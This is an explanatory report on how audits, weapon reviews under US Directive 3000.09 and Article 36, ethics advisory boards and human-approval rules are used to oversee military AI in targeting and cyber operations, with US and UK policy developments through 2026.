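# Audits, ethics boards and human approval as controls on military AI in targeting and cyber operations

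## What is being overseen, and the three instruments

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find and rank targets, guide weapons and act inside computer networks. Some programs sort through drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images to propose targets. Others steer drones or missiles, and a few of these also pick the target. The newest kind used in computer networks is the AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions it has planned, with little or no instruction between steps.

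Governments rely on three instruments to control such systems: audits and tests of the software, boards that review a system or its use, and rules requiring a person to approve or supervise each action. All three predate AI and took shape when large staffs spent days preparing a list of targets.

### One target, from first image to damage report

Targeting is mostly staff work, and most of it happens long before anyone fires. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a US targeting manual, defines targeting as choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each, in a cycle of six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a very similar NATO cycle, based on targeting courses, war games and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The phases overlap in practice, and staff often go back a step.

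Take an invented target: a warehouse at the edge of a town, which may or may not hold artillery shells.

People carry out phase one. The commander sets the aim, here to cut the supply of shells to one stretch of the front. The commander also sets priorities and limits on harm to civilians, and decides who else may approve targets.

Phase two is target development, where software can take over much of the work. A decision-support system (software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions but does not itself use force) compares weeks of satellite images, picks out trucks that arrive only at night, links them to intercepted calls and marks the warehouse on a map as a probable ammunition depot. An analyst then vets the claim by checking whether the intelligence behind it is right. Someone else validates the target by asking whether a strike would serve the commander's aim and comply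 with the law and the rules of engagement. If the warehouse passes, a unit nominates it, and it goes on a ranked list that the commander or a delegate approves.

In phase three, specialists work out which weapon to use and how many they need, which depends on whether the commander wants to put the building out of use for a week or destroy the shells inside it. Software can estimate the damage, including to the houses next door. In phase four, the commander decides and assigns forces, with a military lawyer available to advise. In phase five, the unit plans and carries out its mission, and the crew may be the last people able to notice a school bus in the yard. In phase six, analysts use software to compare images from before and after the strike.

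All this is slow for a planned air strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the standard US timetable as 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flights. Target development takes about 24 of those hours, much of it spent on spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. The staff have far less time for a target that turns up unexpectedly, such as a rocket launcher driving out of the warehouse. They then use a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage), usually within the current day's operations.

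AI has already reduced the labour needed for targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In artillery strikes, once a person approves, the same software sends the target data and the order to fire to the guns. Few of those 2,000 people can have had the authority to approve a strike, but they read, compared and corrected information, and each had some chance of noticing a mistake. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so a rule about the final approval does not cover most of the work.

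The division of labour between people and AI may shift further. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished version of its targeting doctrine. Amoussou (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that a human operator starts every action under the existing procedures, but under the new version AI could start some steps with a person supervising. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

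### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the "loop"

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could by then detect and destroy enemy radars by itself. Under the US definition, semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

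A weapon's hardware does not determine which category it belongs to. Anduril, a US arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. An operator's selection of a target can also become outdated. In a hypothetical from Just Security, an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the operator's choice still counts as selecting each tank that the swarm then hunts down.

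A decision-support system produces information and has no warhead. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by whether they produce a description, a prediction or a recommendation. For the warehouse, these could be a map of truck movements, a forecast that the shells will leave on Thursday, or advice to use two bombs of a certain size on Wednesday night. The advice narrows the officer's choice much more than the map does, though the officer formally decides in either case.

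Rules written for weapons can fail to cover such software. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves the action. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the action goes ahead if that person does nothing.

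The distinction between being in the loop and on the loop is less solid than it looks, because it depends on which process is meant. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. The driver, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The warehouse raises the same difficulty. The officer who approves the strike is in the loop for the strike, but perhaps nobody was in the loop when the software selected which of a thousand buildings an analyst should examine.

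DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. Nadibaidze and colleagues share the worry that a person in the loop can still be a rubber stamp.

Two broader standards are meant to fill that gap. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each engagement. In 2016 US diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the setting. Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt this standard for targeting. Neither term has an agreed test, so governments that endorse the same term can run quite different systems.

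### What the law asks of a reviewer

Whoever approves the strike on the warehouse has to apply three duties from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The reviewer must ask whether the building was correctly identified as a depot and whether it is still one.

Proportionality applies even if the answer is yes. The reviewer must weigh the civilian harm a strike would probably cause against the military advantage it would probably bring, and refuse if the harm would be excessive. A reviewer would refuse a strike on twenty shells beside an occupied block of flats but approve one on two thousand shells in an empty field.

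The duty of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose a weapon and a time of attack that reduce the danger to civilians, warn people where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change.

Image recognition can help with the first duty, because deciding whether something is a depot is a classification problem. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software, because it weighs two unlike things and depends on what the commander hopes to gain. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and doubt that doing so is technically possible. The commander remains responsible for proportionality whatever the software does. CNN reported in spring 2026 that the law otherwise places no explicit limits on where in the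 sequence armed forces may use AI.

### Audits, boards and approval

In an algorithmic audit, people other than a system's builders carry out a structured check of its data, error rates, records and actual use. The auditors may come from a military testing office, an inspectorate or an outside body. Before the system is fielded, they can run the software on images with known answers. Afterwards, they can compare its recommendations with what troops found. They can also find patterns across strikes that no one could see in a single strike, provided that records were kept and they are given access. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires that relevant personnel be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources.

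Even software with a low error rate can produce many false positives, meaning things that it wrongly marks as targets. Suppose the software scans 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are depots. It finds 90 of the depots and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 buildings, which is 99. More than half of the 189 buildings on its list are then false positives. In a town with fewer depots, the same software would produce a list with a higher share of false positives. Assaad and Dorsey make a related point about tests in general, which is that no dataset captures everything about a battlefield, especially one that civilians move in and out of. An audit also rarely stops anything by itself, because a commander or an official has to act on its findings.

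Boards work mainly from documents. In a weapon review, military lawyers and officials examine a weapon's design, test results and intended use to check that it is lawful and meets policy before it is fielded. An ethics review board assesses a system or its proposed use against stated principles, and may sit in a ministry or in the company that sells the software. Some boards can block a project and others can only advise, but it is often unclear from the name which kind a board is.

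Boards of either kind judge the use described to them. Users can change that use later, as they did when Maven went from analysing video to targeting. Unless someone sends the system back for another review, the board will not have assessed the new use.

Human approval comes at the moment of decision. An officer, operator or commander reviews what the system presents and approves or rejects it, and a rejection can stop that strike before anyone is hurt. But the person sees only a small part of the evidence, usually a screen with an image, a label and perhaps a score, and knows little about how the software produced them. A writer on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit.

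Approval is also where automation bias matters most. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the screen labels the warehouse a depot while live drone video shows people carrying mattresses inside. An officer with automation bias might approve anyway, assuming that soldiers sleep there. Even a diligent officer may do this, because it is sensible to trust the next label if the last forty were right, and there is no easy way to tell which label needs a second look.

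### When the other side misreads an intrusion

Operations inside computer networks add a danger that exists even when they hit the intended target. For example, a cyber unit in country A might break into a power company in country B only to read its records. The company supplies an air base, and the records show when the base is busy. To be able to return, the unit steals an administrator's password and leaves a hidden program behind.

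Engineers in B find the program. The same access would let an intruder cut power to the base, and the engineers can't tell from the code which of the two A had in mind. In a tense week, B's leaders may conclude that A is preparing an attack. They disperse their aircraft, break into A's power grid in return, or strike first. The war that follows is an example of inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts increase the intensity or scope of a conflict without anyone intending that result.

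An approver in A could have found the target, the code and the legal basis all in order and still have let this happen, because the harm came from what people in B believed. An AI agent makes approval even harder. A person may approve mapping the company's network, but the agent then chooses the route, which may go through a control system that a cautious human operator would have left alone.

The value of a check in targeting or cyber operations therefore depends on details that the phrase "human oversight" leaves out. It matters whether the reviewer examined the software, a proposed use, a list of targets or one strike. It also matters who the reviewer was, whether they answered to the people who wanted the operation to go ahead, how much time they had, whether they saw the underlying evidence or only the system's conclusion, and whether a refusal would have stopped anything.

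## Weapon reviews under US Directive 3000.09 and Article 36

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012, and the Department of Defense replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The full text is public and includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs a review by senior officials.

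Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon system. It also does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted before the revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it.

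Designers must instead meet the looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander who releases twenty self-targeting drones over one valley for one hour might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

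### The two senior reviews

Every weapon covered by Directive 3000.09 has to pass tests and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons must also be approved twice by senior officials.

The first senior review comes before formal development, which begins roughly when a programme moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. Laboratory work and early prototypes come earlier, so they need no approval. The second review comes before fielding, which the directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it. A prototype sent to a war zone therefore counts as fielded.

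Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. At either stage, any one of the three can stop the weapon by refusing. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners advises them, and all its members represent offices of the department.

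The first review usually takes place before the weapon is finished, so officials mainly examine its design and plans. They must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request the operator's input. They also check that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that the design guards against failures and hacking, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review.

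To pass the second review, the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. The department must have shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and must have a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. It must also have completed a full legal review.

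None of these requirements sets a numerical limit. The directive has no maximum share of attacks that may hit the wrong target, although it requires the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It requires "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. Two groups of officials could therefore reach different decisions from the same test report while both following the policy.

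### Three systems on the flow chart

The flow chart asks whether a weapon fits one of four descriptions, any of which exempts it from senior review:

- it falls within an earlier approval, or its only intended use is semi-autonomous;
- it defends crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against equipment such as missiles, while an operator supervises;
- it defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels in the same way;
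- it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does.

The first example is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The army wants to send it over a valley, where it will choose and destroy rocket launchers on its own. Nobody has approved a similar weapon, and it is designed to attack and kill, so it fits none of the four descriptions and needs both reviews.

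The same drone can be exempt from senior review if the service plans to use it differently. If an operator selects three particular launchers from live video and the drone only homes in on those, it counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt, even though its hardware and software are unchanged. Selecting a particular formation of tanks also qualifies, but selecting a model of tank does not. The exemption therefore depends largely on the use that a service declares. Two rules make the exemption harder to abuse. A weapon that can operate in both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review, and commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

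The second system protects a warship. It detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it. This is also an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from the senior review because it is supervised, fires at equipment, and defends a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one by one. The exemption makes sense for the crew, who might otherwise die waiting for a decision, but it also applies when a supervisor has the least time to notice a mistake.

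Tests and legal review still apply to the ship's system, and officials are supposed to document why it is exempt. None of these requirements apply to the third system, software that only recommends targets. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so its flow chart does not apply to a program that ranks a thousand buildings for an analyst. The same function would be covered if it were built into a missile launcher, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue potential targets to operators and prioritise selected ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

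The directive also excludes computer network operations. Its list of exclusions begins with "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." A drone that chose and bombed a substation would have needed two senior approvals, but an AI agent that chose the same substation and shut it down through its control system would have needed neither under the directive, although a nearby hospital might lose power in both cases. Separate rules govern who approves cyber operations. The directive gives no reason for the exclusion. It also binds only the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

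In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

### Article 36 and software that keeps changing

Treaty law also requires a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts.

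More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. Israel and India are not parties either. Pentagon policy has nevertheless required American lawyers to review weapons since the 1970s.

Article 36 is in some ways broader than Directive 3000.09. It makes no exception for defensive weapons, cyber tools or urgent need, and the phrase "means or method of warfare" may be broad enough to include software that recommends targets, though states disagree about that. But an Article 36 review only has to determine whether using a weapon would be lawful, so a lawful weapon that is unreliable in fog could pass.

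Compliance is the larger problem. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, create a body to check that reviews happen or require anyone to publish the results. Estimates usually put the number of states known to have a standing review process at about twenty. Others may review weapons without disclosing it or case by case, and a country that buys its weapons abroad may rely on the seller's assurances, although the duty to review applies to buyers too.

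A single review also suits a bomb better than it suits software, because a bomb will be much the same ten years after lawyers examine it. Suppose they approve a drone whose software recognises rocket launchers and seldom mistakes a tractor for one. The enemy starts hiding launchers under netting, and engineers retrain the software on new images. It now finds the hidden launchers, but it also marks tractors under tarpaulins as launchers. The drone looks the same and has the same name, but the test results the lawyers relied on came from the old version of the software. The error rate can change even without an update, if the unit moves from desert to farmland.

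Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to test a weapon again after changes to its software, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. A new senior review is necessary if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The working group will advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks. Several updates that each look minor could together produce a different weapon. The directive also makes rapid reprogramming a condition of fielding. The department wants fast updates so that engineers can correct faults, but each correction is also a change that the original reviewers have not seen.

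### What the reviews have stopped

Almost nothing is public about senior reviews of weapons under Directive 3000.09. In 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. The outlet said this could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon with the features that trigger the review, or that any such weapon had received a waiver.

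The Pentagon's later answers were less informative. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming on the matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. The public therefore has no list of weapons that the senior officials approved, sent back for changes or refused.

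The Congressional Research Service lists three recent laws that require the secretary of defence to keep Congress informed. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. Some legislators may therefore know how often the review has stopped a weapon.

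Without those figures, people disagree about what the directive is for. In 2022 CSIS described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous", and needing six approvals from very busy people is a deterrent. A programme manager can avoid the review by leaving the choice of targets to an operator. If many do so, the directive restrains weapons at the design stage and there would be no refusals to count, which would fit the Pentagon's answer in 2019.

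The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, thought the 2023 version of the directive seemed intended to make it easier to advance autonomous weapons by clarifying the approval process. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the update brought clarity more than substantial change, and praised it for this. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who signed the directive, said it would help the United States lead in safety and in developing and deploying new systems.

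The directive's text alone better supports the second reading. It sets out how a developer can get an autonomous weapon approved, but identifies no weapon that officials must always refuse. How much it restrains therefore depends on the officials who sign the approvals and how much pressure they are under to approve.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defence, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered yearly reviews of the directive, which according to CSIS gives the policy its first fixed revision cycle.

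The memorandum gives few instructions for the new directive's content. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also calls for testing and for reliable, controllable systems. But the memorandum never uses the words "human judgment", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person on the loop could do.

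A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS later that month for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

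A defence official told NOTUS in a statement that existing policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. This may be true in practice, but it is wrong about the directive itself. The 2023 text defines weapons that engage targets without further input from an operator and sets out how to get them approved. If the Pentagon wants an operator always in the loop, the revision would have to add that rule.

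Critics feared a weaker directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Several weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as part of the directive. Horowitz was less worried about the directive's revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

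By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, neither a revised directive nor an official explanation for a delay had become public. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. It did not publish the targeting doctrine it approved in April, and the law requires it to notify only the defence committees of changes to the directive. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, and it is unknown what a new version would change.

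Hegseth has also put pressure on reviewers of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews go to the department's top lawyers through that task force's own legal adviser. Many of these weapons defend bases against equipment, so they need no senior review if an operator supervises them, and only the ordinary checks apply. An official who wants another month of tests must now report that caution as a risk. This may be reasonable when drones are flying over bases, but it places a burden on reviewers who refuse a request and adds none for those who approve it.

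### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would put more of the policy into law, including the existing review process and a requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which auditors could examine after a strike. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

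The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A phrase about "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force comes from Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he aimed to keep authority over lethal force with people.

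The bill would not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill requires that the weapons keep records and have a way to be stopped, but NOTUS observed that it does not spell out what human judgment would look like. A person might have four seconds or forty minutes to look at a target. The bill also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, in the same year that the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

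The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the detail to the department. The Senate bill had not reached the floor in June, and that summer Liang thought the new rules' path through Congress was uncertain.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon means to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo,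 the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not provide it. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon create a similar command.

The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Many of them will be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Under the 2023 rules, the same few officials would review the others, twice for each new design and again after each substantial change. They could end up reading summaries, granting approvals that cover whole families of drones, or asking for waivers.

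### The UN conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group spent three years on a draft text. In March 2026 the draft's central standard was "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported, which combines the American term, "judgment", with the one campaigners prefer, "control". According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states willing to start negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during that month's session. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

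The treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Farge (2026), in an article of the same title, attributes the weakened result to Russian opposition.

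The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for states to agree a legally binding treaty by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Decisions in 2028 will still require consensus, so the states that opposed a binding text this time will be able to block one then.

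## Ethics boards and company limits on military use

Everyone who reviews a weapon under Directive 3000.09 works for the Pentagon. Defence ministries have also asked outsiders for advice on AI, mostly academics, engineers and business people, but these advisers had no power to stop a project. Several technology companies have set their own limits on how armed forces may use their products. A company can refuse to supply its own product, as Google did in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026.

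### The Pentagon's five principles

Ashton Carter, who issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, founded the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring ideas from the technology industry into the Pentagon. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and its members included a founder of LinkedIn, a retired admiral and an astrophysicist. In 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the board to propose ethical principles for military AI. It spent 15 months consulting experts and holding public meetings, and agreed on five principles in October 2019. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, adopted an edited version in February 2020.

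Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People should remain responsible for an AI system, and its builders should try to reduce unintended bias. Staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its data and design. Engineers should define what the system is for and test it for those uses throughout its life. Operators should be able to switch it off if it does something unintended.

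Esper's edits weakened the text in a few places. The board wanted people to be responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the department removed that word. The board proposed to "avoid" bias that could harm people, in combat or elsewhere, but the department promised only to "minimize" bias. The board also wanted a way to shut down systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", and the department kept this requirement but removed the mention of escalation.

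The board influenced policy, since the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles. But the board did not review individual weapons, and the Pentagon has not publicly named any programme it stopped or changed because of the principles.

Such advisers also depend on the defence secretary for their seats. Lloyd Austin dismissed the board's members, along with hundreds of other Pentagon advisers, within weeks of taking office in 2021. In January 2026 the department merged the board with its science advisers.

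Hegseth issued an AI strategy that same month, with a different idea of responsible AI. He wanted models without ideological tuning and "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). The strategy did not repeal the five principles and did not need to, because none of them gives a supplier any say in how the Pentagon uses a product.

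### The British panel

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, chaired by one of its most senior civil servants. The ministry said the panel offered "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on AI policy but had no authority to make decisions.

Officials at the UK Ministry of Defence had already written a set of ethical principles for AI when the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel first met in March 2021. They had consulted more than 120 people for over a year, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). The ministry published its principles in 2022 and says the panel's expertise underpins them. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor who sat on the panel, described a smaller role to a House of Lords committee. "All we have done is to be provided with a draft" and give feedback, she said, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's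 AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*. She called the panel a good effort but hoped nobody would think it sufficient.

The panel had members from inside and outside the ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) includes two lieutenant generals and the ministry's director general for security policy. Those present in December 2025 included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, a professor of applied ethics, and Richard Moyes, whose campaign group Article 36 wants rules on autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof, who wrote the study of NATO targeting, was also a member.

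At first the panel worked in private. The campaign group Drone Wars UK (2023) obtained papers through a freedom of information request showing that independent members had repeatedly asked for openness while the ministry refused to publish the minutes. The ministry reversed its position that September, during the Lords inquiry, and later published minutes routinely.

The panel's published agendas concern policy. Members discussed the Lords report in January 2024 and how to put the ministry's AI policy into practice that May. In December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials wanted ideas for updating that policy. The minutes do not mention any individual weapon or targeting program, although the government had announced a £1 billion targeting network earlier that year.

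The members nevertheless raised the right problems. They wanted the ministry to give people ways to disagree with a machine, and to consider AI agents, automation bias and the ethical risks of not using AI. A guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told them that a false output from decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The ministry should therefore check whether users can challenge the software. In the discussion afterwards, someone pointed out that software used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. Someone else suggested tracking where several AI systems had each informed a small step, and who had checked them.

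Members also asked to meet more often. This was only their eleventh meeting in almost five years, and the ministry had not confirmed who would chair the panel. The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. There is no public example of the panel changing a weapon, a purchase or an operation. Its traceable results are some influence on the 2022 principles and, with help from campaigners and the Lords, the publication of its minutes.

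### JSP 936 and the Digital Targeting Web

British projects are approved separately, under a rule book that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers AI throughout defence, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it also applies to software that only recommends targets. It requires AI to comply with the law and with the five British principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

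A project team assesses the ethical risks of the planned use early, records how it will reduce them, and updates the assessment as the system changes. A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main defence organisation oversees the work. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases can go to ministers. A tool that sorts spare parts might be approved within its own unit, while one that ranks people as targets should need approval at a much higher level. All these approvers belong to the government that wants the system, and no refusal has been made public.

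The Digital Targeting Web, a £1 billion network that will link sensors, commanders and weapons across the British forces, will be a hard test of these rules. The ethics panel's minutes do not mention it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported in May 2026 that the first parts were due that year and the full network in 2027. It also noted that Britain has a policy of "meaningful human control" and does not use lethal autonomous weapons.

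In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks possible suppliers for software that automatically identifies targets from all available sources and presents them to users. One of its guiding principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", includes working at machine speed and keeping audit trails that nobody can alter. The ministry also requires people to stay in the loop, with operators validating the software's output. This conflicts with working at machine speed, because having a person validate every target slows the network to that person's pace.

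*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London think tank RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If thirty officers divided those targets equally, each would have 100 to check and less than five minutes for each one, even working an eight-hour shift without breaks. The paper warns, in a passage carried by the UK Defence Journal, that chasing a set number of targets in a set time can increase lethality but risks removing human judgment from war.

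British policy may be moving away from human approval of each strike. Drone Wars UK cites a Financial Times headline from summer 2026 reporting that the military was looking at lethal strikes without human approval. The group also reports that ministers gave a new £100 million AI taskforce exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030, and calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

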